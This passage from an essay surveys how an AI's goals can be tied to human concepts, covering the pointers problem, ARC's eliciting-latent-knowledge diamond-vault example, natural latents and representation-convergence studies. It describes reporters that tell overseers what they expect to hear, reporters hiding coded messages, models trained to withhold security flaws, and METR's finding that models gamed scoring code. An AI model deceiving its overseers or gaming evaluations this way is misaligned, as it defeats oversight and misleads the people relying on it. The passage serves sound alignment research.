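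Yudkowsky doesn't claim that logic requires this. A person who had stopped caring about warmth and a person who valued moving particles would both be consistent, and neither would want to become like the other. Only someone who is still confused has a decision to make, and he appeals to that person's sense that it would be strange to end up valuing nothing. An AI might lack that sense, and then its designers would have to build in the default.

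The principle is easiest to apply when one old thing corresponds to one new thing. But if the people had also valued the heat of chilli peppers, they would discover that peppers and fires are hot in different ways. They could go on valuing both, or the discovery could change how they felt about one.

A false theory creates another difficulty. Suppose these people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. Electricity might be the nearest thing to caloric in modern physics, so an agent that looked for the closest match would give them more electricity. Yudkowsky would go back to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory, and attach those feelings to moving particles. For an artificial agent, the closest equivalent might be to return to the original specification and bind it to the new model, instead of translating what the goal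 had become under the mistaken one.

Going back can also discard too much. The belief that everyone has rights is not inborn, and Arbital notes that Christian theology helped to produce the movement against slavery. If someone gave up the theology and went back to the feelings that came before it, they might lose the belief in rights too. Yudkowsky gives arguments both for preserving people's moral theories and for starting again from their feelings, but doesn't settle how much to keep.

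### People face the same problem

Dai argues that human goals face a similar problem to those of the robot that collects change. People's everyday world models divide things into self, other people and plain matter, and people's values refer to these categories. A person can be selfish by treating the part of the model labelled "self" differently from the rest. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of which particles it was made of before it could be selfish. People's values also treat the amount of pain someone is in as a simple quantity, but physics provides no such quantity.

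Most people have learned that everything is made of particles without losing their goals. One reader of Dai's essay remarked that knowing apples are made of atoms has never made them hard to eat. Dai's explanation is that people keep their old models, along with the values defined on them, and use physics only for certain calculations, so they don't have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain or as themselves. Dai doubts this would still work if people could make huge numbers of copies of themselves or merge their minds. Someone who believes in equal votes would then have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person should have a thousand votes.

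LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example, because it can make the person's motives seem pointless. Dai thinks this is a mild crisis at most, because removing gods from a model that also contains oneself, other people and matter changes it much less than replacing it with a model of particles would. But a small change to a model can still badly damage a goal if most of the goal depended on the part that was removed, as it did for the people who lived to please their ancestors' ghosts.

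Dai also considers that there may be no satisfactory translation. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices and would accept only a principled method, but evolution put human world models together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate the values defined on them. Some despair about a universe of particles would then be justified. Another reader saw the opposite problem, that too many translations may qualify. If a translation only has to keep the robot collecting change in the house it was built for, a great many will do, and they may differ on everything outside the house.

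## Pointing an AI at things that exist in a human's model of the world

When people build an AI to act for them, they have to carry a goal from their own world model to the AI's, much as de Blanc's agent had to carry its goal from its old model to a new one when it discovered a fifth cell in its corridor. Kosoy considers the two problems very similar, with two agents in place of one agent that changes its mind. De Blanc had both models written out as tables, but nobody can do that for a person's model, so the AI has to work from what people say and do.

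John Wentworth described this difficulty in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*. He hopes readers will see that the pointing is the hard part of "pointing to values". Demski's essay of the same name is a commentary on Wentworth's.

### The genocide that nobody sees

Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures from different possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The pictures usually don't show it, so he ranks those worlds about as high as peaceful ones. Occasionally a picture includes a news broadcast about mass graves, and he ranks that world low. The AI may learn that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

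Suppose the AI then expects a massacre, which will appear in the pictures unless someone suppresses the news. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Probability of no massacre | Probability that the pictures show no massacre |
|---|---|---|
| Send peacekeepers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Close the local newspapers | 0 | 0.95 |

An AI that had learned to produce highly ranked pictures would close the newspapers.

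Wentworth starts from the claim that people mostly value latent variables in their own models of the world, such as other people, trees and cars. People may care about differences they cannot see, such as whether a smiling person is in pain.

Wentworth adds that people value the actual state of these things, not their own estimate of it. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, you can hope she is living happily even if you will never find out. He also imagines paying someone to engrave your name on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the engraver leaves it off, you don't get what you wanted, even though you will never know. An AI that tricked you into thinking things were going well would fail you in the same way.

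Wentworth argues that people can value things they have never thought about, because an agent can choose without calculating its whole utility. If your utility is the sum of everyone's happiness, you can decide whether to help a neighbour by working out only what your help would change. The happiness of a stranger in Mumbai is the same either way, so it cancels out. You can therefore value the stranger's happiness without ever considering it, but your choices then give an AI no evidence that you do.

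The AI's model may also lack variables for things that people value, even when those things are real, unlike the ghosts in the earlier example. Demski points out that many psychologists now think of depression as a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. An AI could model how poor sleep, low mood and isolation affect each other without having a variable for depression.

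Finally, people giving feedback can rank worlds only by what they believe about them, so their rankings can't correct for what they have failed to notice.

Together, these claims imply that the AI may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but if it uses its own, the things the person values may not be defined in it. To avoid both problems, someone would have to solve the pointers problem and also define what it means for a person's latent variable to "correspond" to something outside their model, precisely enough to give the AI an objective.

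Wentworth argues that having people rank the AI's possible actions instead of the pictures would avoid this problem only if those people had accurate models and unlimited time to think. Real people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit into their model at all. For example, someone in the Middle Ages could not have judged a plan to edit genes.

### Whose beliefs the AI should use

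Demski thinks the AI should adopt the person's values and also their prior, the probabilities they start with before seeing the evidence. He argues that an AI that had the person's values but used its own beliefs could make plans the person had no reason to trust. For example, if the AI believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, its plans for the moon would not be acceptable even if its values were perfect.

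An AI that starts from a person's prior can still correct their mistakes. Suppose a patient thinks a new drug has a 20% chance of working, while the AI's own model gives it 95%. The patient also knows that models like this one predict success for 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. An AI that started from the patient's prior would treat its model's prediction as evidence and raise the probability from 20% to about 69% (odds of 1:4 become 9:4). It would go higher if the patient had stronger evidence that the model was reliable. Demski concludes that using the patient's prior loses nothing, because the AI will trust a better model whenever the patient would have reason to.

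Demski means the prior that people would endorse after reflection, not the one that could be extracted from their brains or behaviour. This is his answer to the objection that human beliefs are often irrational, which he reports led readers to strongly resist an earlier version of his idea.

This also lets Demski say what it would mean for an AI to understand depression better than we do. We would have to believe that its estimates track the truth. Agreement with our own estimates would be the wrong test, because the AI could pass it by fooling us. Demski compares trusting the AI to trusting a psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone is, when the psychiatrist has a Nobel Prize, excellent philosophical training and a record of better treatments. The comparison is reasonable for depression, where people can see whether patients recover. It helps less with the distant genocide, because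 the people who would have to judge the AI's accuracy can't check it.

Kosoy objects instead to the assumption that a person has a fixed model. People keep learning, so she thinks it is better to treat what looks like a person's model as a prior over many models they might come to accept. Their values must then apply to all of those models, and she tries to explain how with a rule that every hypothesis must add detail to one coarse model. This makes the dilemma less severe, because a person's values are no longer tied to one mistaken theory.

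To infer a user's goals and prior from their behaviour, the AI in Kosoy's proposal has to assume that the user already acts nearly as well as that prior allows. An AI with the same goals and prior should then do no better than the user, which makes it unclear why anyone would need the AI. Kosoy answers that the AI has different sensors and ways of acting, including a computer it can program, which lets it consider hypotheses too complicated for the user. The assumption about behaviour seems the weaker part of her account. Plenty of people smoke while wishing they didn't, and an AI that assumed they were acting well could mistake the habit for something they valued.

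### Finding a concept and caring about it

Another objection, from a reader of Wentworth's essay, is that an advanced AI would understand English well enough to know what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to refer to. People could then find the right variables in the AI's model just by describing what they wanted.

Wentworth replied that the AI also has to act on what it understands. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often he presses a button, and he promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. Even if the AI understands exactly what he wants, it has no reason to avoid a design with harmful side effects that he is unlikely to notice before he presses the button.

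The reader answered that this was a separate problem. You could talk to an alien until you both agree on what human happiness is, and then find that the alien doesn't care about it. You would have found the concept in the alien's model, and the remaining problem would be motivation. This alien and a child who wants ghosts to be happy need quite different things.

The reader then described four aliens that people could influence in different ways, to show that what counts as a good pointer depends on the listener. Wentworth thought all four cases involved the same task of specifying the right thing and nothing else.

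| How people can influence the alien | What they have to get right |
|---|---|
| It obeys any command it understands | The command covers everything important that the alien would not guess |
| It responds to rewards | The rewards favour the intended thing and nothing that merely resembles it |
| It needs brain surgery | The surgeons choose the neurons for the right concept |
| It changes only through thousands of years of selection | As with rewards, though the alien starts with less helpful tendencies |

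The distinction is still useful because a failure to find a concept and a failure to make an agent care about it need different remedies. A clearer explanation would help an obedient alien that had misunderstood, but not an alien that understood and didn't care.

Another reader doubted that the AI would even understand what people mean. Its concept of a fusion generator might include only the most efficient way to produce fusion, while a person's concept includes safety. Physicists have likewise kept using words such as "gravity" after new theories changed what they meant by them. A later reader thought language models had already settled the matter. A robot controlled by such a model, when asked to pass the butter, picks up the butter on the table and doesn't look for better butter further away.

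METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence that models can understand what users want and still not do it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models from several developers tasks in programming and AI research. Some of the models cheated to get impossibly high scores, by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task setup. When asked, they disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users didn't want them. Unclear instructions probably don't explain the cheating, since METR had tested the instructions on both people and AI agents.

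Researchers can also deliberately create a gap between what a model knows and what it reports. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trained language models to look for security flaws in code and to withhold what they found when they judged that their overseer didn't know the answer. The models could still find the flaws, which shows that a model can have an answer without giving it. Because Finke trained them to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

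The cheating models that METR tested seem to have had a usable concept of what the user wanted, but it didn't control what they did. Their disavowals of cheating are weaker evidence about what they represented during the task, because a model that learned from human writing could condemn cheating just because people usually do, whether or not it had classed its own action as cheating at the time. Ruling this out would require a method that elicits what the model represents rather than what a person would expect to hear.

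### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center calls this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes the footage so far from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, and the AI carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

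Some action sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief replace it with a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. The videos look equally good, and the actions may be too complicated for people to follow. But the predictor can correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft only if its calculations somehow account for the screen, so the information people need is somewhere in those calculations.

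Installing more cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI can fool. They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. To do this, they add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

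The result could be either of two very different reporters, a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. Suppose a person's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag", while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and picks the matching value. A human simulator does not use most of the predictor's calculations. It uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

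| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond openly | An empty stand | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind an undetectable screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters agree on the first two cases, which people can label correctly, and disagree on the third, which a person would label incorrectly. Both reporters get a perfect score if people answer every training question correctly, but the human simulator scores better if people make mistakes, just as John Smith's medical record fitted the nurse's labels better than his health did.

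If training produces the human simulator, the reporter does not serve its purpose. The search will again favour plans that fool people, because those plans now produce a reassuring answer as well as a video that looks good.

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model and a human's. This is Wentworth's pointers problem, restricted to simple questions of fact. Christiano and colleagues exclude borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond one atom at a time over many years, and ask only for answers that are not clearly wrong.

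### Why better labels don't separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for any plausible situation where that method would fail. They reject a method after one failure because they want one that will still work when AI systems become much more capable than people.

The builder first suggests that someone operate the vault by hand, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulated an ideal observer who checked all 100 weaknesses would match every label.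 That reporter would still fail if the AI later used a fact about transistors that no human knew.

The builder then suggests having AI assistants help people learn more science so they can understand and label such attacks. The breaker replies that teaching people everything the predictor has learned may take far more resources than training the predictor did. For example, a neural network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone has the resources to train one that can also explain why they fold that way.

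A third idea is for people to adopt whichever world model predicts best, even one they would never have discovered themselves. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People using it could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there, so the builder again faces the original problem of matching two models.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases of this mismatch in which an AI's internal calculations don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They don't think new physics is the most likely source of the mismatch. They also consider an AI that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes.

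Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent itself considers most probable. A weather-reporting AI could honestly report sunshine and be wrong. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent will be honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

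The difficulty appears when the agent meets new cases. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes in training, but would miss some subtle flaws in other code. An AI could learn to predict either whether code is correct or how the engineer would label it, and would earn full reward in training either way. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable agents may produce an AI that predicts the engineer's labels. If the engineer also makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent capable enough to maximise its reward will copy the engineer's labels, including the mistakes.

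The paper's title is stronger than its result. When the labels are perfect, the theorem shows that honesty can't be guaranteed, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Training might happen to favour the honest agent, and a method that examined agents' internal workings could distinguish between agents that behaved alike. The result is still more pessimistic than Wentworth's argument in one respect. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the people share the same variables, so the problem arises even if every human concept has an exact counterpart in the AI.

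### Proposals that look inside the predictor

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas that could get past its counterexamples. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Many proposals tried to exploit some difference between a direct translator and a human simulator other than the answers they give in training.

One such difference is sensitivity to the predictor's internal state. If a real diamond and a hidden theft produce the same video, a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, but a direct translator doesn't. Designers could therefore reward a reporter for answers that vary with that state. But a dishonest reporter could earn this reward without telling the truth, by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

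Other contestants wanted to reward the reporter for answers that helped a second AI with some task, since random stories would be of little use. The reporter could then pass information to the second AI in code, for instance by varying its phrasing. Even if designers allowed only fixed answers, the reporter might encode information in its replies to questions that people couldn't check, such as what was happening on the far side of the moon.

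Another proposal is to penalise sudden changes in the AI's answers when the world has barely changed. For example, a screen might go up in front of the camera during each of ten thefts, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth theft it takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two frames, so a human simulator that reported the first nine thefts suddenly reports that all is well. However, designers can't measure how much the world has changed. They can measure only how much the predictor's internal state has changed, and the two may not match. If the predictor stored its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" would barely change its internal state but would have a large effect on the right answer.

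These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Several depend on further pessimistic assumptions, such as a reporter that can hide messages easily, and the Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that failed only under new assumptions of this kind. Some of these proposals might still be useful to a designer who wants an improvement but doesn't need a guarantee.

### Whether the matching could be automatic

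One response to the 2021 report questioned whether any automatic method could achieve the report's goal. It considers an algorithm that takes a predictor and a set of easy cases with correct human labels, and produces a reporter. The reporter must be safe, meaning it never answers yes when the truth is no, and it must correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Even these modest requirements could be enough to cover every case, because the algorithm could be repeated. Suppose that the diamond is safe in 1,000 possible cases and that people can recognise 400 of them. The first reporter recognises at least one more. The designers add that case to the labelled set, train a new predictor and run the algorithm again. After at most 600 rounds, the reporters would together recognise all 1,000 cases and would never wrongly answer yes.

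The response calls this suspicious because some cases would be very strange, and deciding them seems to require knowing what people value. Suppose surgery turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would look healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A diamond turned into its mirror image would be as good as before. An algorithm whose training labels only answered factual questions would have to treat the same change as serious for the dog and trivial for the diamond.

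Several readers replied that the algorithm does not need to settle strange cases. The reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the AI could look for plans that left the diamond clearly safe. Many situations have an unambiguous right answer but are too complicated for people to judge, and those are the ones that matter for the vault. The argument's defenders responded that an algorithm would also need to understand people's values to know when a concept no longer clearly applied.

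The readers have the stronger case about the vault. An algorithm could be very cautious about what counts as clear and still detect a stolen diamond. At every round, the repeated procedure also needs a new predictor that has worked out something useful about the remaining cases, and nobody has shown that designers could keep finding one. By its own account, the argument does not prove impossibility. It is stronger against the hope that a method for factual questions could also settle what people would want in circumstances they have never imagined.

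### Where the work stands in 2026

Some researchers now try to use knowledge that models don't normally express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that other methods can recover truth-related information from inside them. It proposes training a model with evaluators that range from less to more reliable, and telling the model which kind applies. This would encourage the model to represent the difference between good and bad oversight. After training, people would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. But no ideal evaluator would have taken part in the training, so the model could still learn to satisfy an unusually careful human instead.

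Other researchers are building better tests of whether a method draws out hidden knowledge, which require a model known to have some. Finke argues that existing test models fall short, and that a useful one must also resist attempts to extract what it hides. Finke's strongest model resisted extraction substantially better than earlier ones, without becoming less selective or losing its skill. It is a good test for methods meant to expose deliberate concealment, but it doesn't test the harder mismatch that Christiano and colleagues describe, because the model and its overseer both have the concept of a security flaw.

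## Whether different learners form the same concepts

Christiano and colleagues worry about an AI whose internal calculations don't match any human concept. How often this happens depends on whether different learners tend to form the same concepts. Wentworth expects they do. If he is right, designers could tie a goal to a concept they share with the AI, and the goal could still apply after the AI's world model changed, as long as the new model contained the same concept.

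### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and drops the rest. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims:

- For most physical systems, a small summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away from the system.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of learners, including AI systems, will learn and use roughly the same summaries.

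A parked car contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone across the street can predict most of how it will affect them from its position, size and colour. Such summaries could exist even if different AI systems didn't all learn the same ones. AI systems might also all settle on the same summaries while people used different ones.

The third claim is that learners will use the summaries, which requires more than representing them. A network may contain information about Smith's health that a researcher can read out, even though none of its predictions depend on it. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a search for information that could be read out of BERT and ELMo, two early language models. The researchers trained a yes-or-no classifier on the models' internal representations and forced it to sort its cases into subclasses that nobody had labelled. One distinction that emerged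 was whether a name belonged to a person. This shows that the models contained the information, but not that either relied on it. If designers tied a goal to a representation that the system didn't use, further training would do nothing to keep that representation accurate.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, looked for conditions that would guarantee a translation between two learners' concepts. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world and make identical predictions about them. Their models may still contain different latent variables. Alice wants to know which of her variables Bob could work out from his own, whatever variables he uses.

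The answer is a natural latent, which has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the variable, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the variable, so it survives if the other part is left out.

Temperature is an example. In a box of gas that has settled down, any sizeable chunk has about the same temperature. Apart from this shared temperature, the motions of the particles in one chunk give almost no information about the motions in a distant one.

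The theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, its value is fixed by any variable that satisfies mediation. Bob's variables must satisfy mediation, because the theorem assumes that they fully explain the connection between the two parts. For the exact case, the proof goes like this:

1. Call the two parts X and Y. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her variable from X alone or from Y alone, and always gets the same answer.
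2. Suppose that Bob's variable has some particular value. By mediation, X and Y are now independent, so the answer from X gives no information about the answer from Y.
3. But the two answers are always equal, so either one reveals the other completely.
4. Both statements can be true only if there is nothing left to reveal. Once Bob's variable has a value, Alice's can have only one value.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X itself as his latent variable, since someone who knows X has nothing more to learn about it from Y. He could also use Y. Alice's variable therefore has to follow from X alone and from Y alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem assumes that her variable satisfies mediation. Without that assumption, a constant would also come with the guarantee, because anyone can work out its value.

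The two conditions offer a way to test for something like Lewis's naturalness without first agreeing on which properties are fundamental in physics. They don't match words to variables, so Alice and Bob would still have to work that out.

### Two thousand tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias (its probability of landing heads), with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone tosses it 2,000 times and splits the results into two halves.

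The bias satisfies mediation exactly. If you know it is 0.6, you expect about 600 heads in the second half, whatever happened in the first. If you don't know the bias, seeing 612 heads in the first half would lead you to expect about 612 in the second.

The bias satisfies redundancy only approximately. The share of heads in 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25 / 1000), so you can estimate the bias from either half to within about 0.016. The two estimates will agree about 86% of the time if you round them to the nearest tenth, but only about 25% of the time if you round them to the nearest hundredth. The halves therefore support a shared concept of roughly how biased the coin is, but not of its exact bias.

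Other variables fail one of the conditions:

| Variable | Does it make the halves independent? | Does each half reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Yes, to within about 0.016 |
| The full record of the first half | Yes | No, the second half says little about it |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Yes, unless the bias is close to 0.5 |

Bob could use the full record of the first half as his latent variable and predict the second half as well as Alice does. He could also estimate the bias from that record. But Alice can't recover the record from the bias, because knowing the bias still leaves, on average, more than 700 bits of the record unknown (one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin). So a goal about the bias would carry over from Alice's model to Bob's, but a goal about whether the 17th toss was heads would not carry over from Bob's model to hers.

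Knowing that the coin favours heads doesn't make the halves independent. With only that information, you would expect about 750 heads in the second half, but about 900 if you then learned that the first half had 900.

Wentworth and Lorell use the same tosses to show that their theorem tolerates small errors. They ask which side came up more often in the first half. Someone who sees only the second half can answer with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the bias can answer with an uncertainty of at most 0.12 bits, or 0.058 with a more careful count of the errors. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is fairly tight.

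### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that Bob could work out the bias, but not that he has a variable for it. If his model stores the full record, he would still have to calculate the bias from it. That calculation is simple for a coin, but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated it can be in other cases. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that learners will represent natural latents directly. A natural latent contains the least information that still satisfies mediation, so a learner with little memory would benefit from storing it and dropping the rest. It also contains all the information that the parts have in common, which is useful to a learner whose inputs are sometimes missing. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to others to show that real training has this effect.

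The assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions is also hard to meet, because an advanced AI would presumably predict better than people do. Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem doesn't always hold when predictions differ slightly. It may still apply to things that people already predict about as well as an AI could, such as where a parked car will be in an hour.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined from either part of the observations alone and that accounts for all the statistical dependence between the two parts. Approximate ones are more common, and how good the approximation is depends on how people divide the observations. Wentworth and Lorell get much weaker guarantees for a die when they treat 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate parts rather than two groups of 500, because a single roll reveals very little about the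 die.

### Pictures and captions

Researchers have looked for convergence by comparing the representations of trained networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They tested it on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption, and counted how many belonged to those ten pictures. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models.

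Some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks score higher on such measures by chance. Wider networks get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common, and deeper ones have more layers to compare, which gives more chances of a good match. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled pairs.

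They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of the whole arrangement. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by agreement about nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

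Two later papers dispute how to read this. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared the shortest networks of links that join all the items. They found that more capable models also agree more about these networks, but that agreement about distances was much weaker. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also argue that the correction for chance can remove a trend when applied to the best match among many layers. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers, so they consider convergence of the overall arrangement an open question.

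Another weakness is that the test used only 1,024 pictures. If only a few of them show cars, two models may pick the same ones as neighbours because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures, and the share of matching neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

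Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall is to be expected, because the ten nearest items among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, agreement stayed about the same at every size. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. This shows that models can agree on fine distinctions, although vision models mostly don't agree with language models on them.

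Captions also leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this by writing captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the gains levelled off between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

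These scores are only indirect evidence of whether a goal can be transferred between models, because low agreement about neighbours doesn't show that either model lacks a concept. Both models might represent a car's make and the angle of the photograph, and differ only in how much each feature affects similarity.

### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to build a translation between two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the models represent texts. They took embeddings of a million texts from one model and embeddings of a million different texts from the other, so no text appeared in both sets. They then trained a network to convert one kind of embedding into the other. The converted embeddings had to be indistinguishable from real ones to a second network, match the originals when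 converted back, and keep their similarities to each other.

To test the result, they converted the embedding of a new text and checked whether the closest of the other model's embeddings belonged to the same text. They compared it with 800 candidates for tweets and 8,192 for other texts. The table gives the worst and best results among pairs of models.

| Test | Correct text closest |
|---|---|
| Texts like those used in training | 82–100% |
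| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–100% |
| Conversion to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 0–72% |

Chance would give well under 1%. Some of the best results are less impressive than they look, because embeddings from models built on the same base network often matched without any conversion. But most pairs did not match before conversion, and it still worked well for them on familiar texts. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs.

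This result is encouraging for anyone hoping to match two world models by structure alone. De Blanc's method could have swapped Smith with his identical brother, but apparently few large sets of texts in the embeddings could be swapped without disturbing the similarities among the rest. However, the models had all learned from human writing, and the translation worked much less reliably on medical records, which were unlike the texts used to train it.

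### Accurate predictions with different concepts

A learner can predict well without using the concepts a person would. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. A learner that had been using Newton's law of gravitation should have found this easy, but the network's answers did not follow the law. It seems to have predicted orbits with narrower rules of thumb. Someone could still calculate the forces from its predicted orbits, so the concept was recoverable in principle, but the network didn't apply it to the new task.

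Agreement between networks can also mislead researchers, because networks may agree without having found anything deep about the world. The LessWrong essay *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems resemble each other because they learn from human records of the world, such as photographs, text and code. On this view, a system that learned from other instruments or at another scale might form different concepts. This is a serious objection to the claim that any capable learner would share our concepts, but it matters less for designers who plan to train their AI on human data.

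*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar structures needn't represent the same thing, or anything at all, and that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking a chance correlation for a representation. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

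### People, health and flourishing

None of these experiments tested whether the things people care about most are natural latents, but the two conditions give some idea of which ones might be.

A particular person probably comes close to being a natural latent. Observations of John Smith on Monday would usually be enough to identify him, and so would observations on Friday. But his identity doesn't account for everything the two sets of observations have in common, since a cold or a new haircut could last all week. The natural latent would therefore be whatever about Smith lasts from Monday to Friday, including his identity. A goal about Smith as an individual would have to distinguish him from a perfect duplicate, which this latent would not do.

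Health is a harder case. Suppose that people are healthy only if their heart and lungs both work well, and that each works well with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other. Health fails the redundancy condition because someone with a good heart still has a 20% chance of having bad lungs, and so of being unhealthy. It also fails mediation because the two organs, though independent overall, become dependent once you know that someone is unhealthy. If you then learn that their heart is good, you can infer that their lungs are bad.

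A particular infection might be a better example, because it could explain why a patient has both a rash and a positive blood test, and either one might be enough to identify it. Depression would be a worse one if, as Demski suggests, it has no single cause.

A translation may still exist when the conditions fail, but it isn't guaranteed. Two learners that both represented hearts and lungs could combine them into the same concept of health. In practice, a translation may lose details. Jha and colleagues converted embeddings of medical records from one model to another and looked for the ten disease descriptions closest to each. When the models were built on different base networks, the ten included a correct description for only 9 to 36% of records, compared with 76 to 100% when they used a single model throughout.

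Flourishing may be the hardest of the three, because people disagree about what it includes. A psychologist could ask people about their friendships, work and health, and look for a single factor that explained the correlations among their answers. If it explained all the correlations, it would satisfy mediation. With enough questions, each half of the questionnaire would also give about the same estimate of the factor, so it would be a natural latent.

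But *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's warning that researchers tend to name such factors and then treat them as real things beyond the data. The psychologist's factor might mostly measure how cheerful people feel when they fill in forms. If so, two AI systems could agree on it perfectly, and a goal of raising it would carry over from one to the other, but achieving that goal would not improve anyone's friendships or work.

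## Experiments on finding objects inside trained networks and setting goals on them

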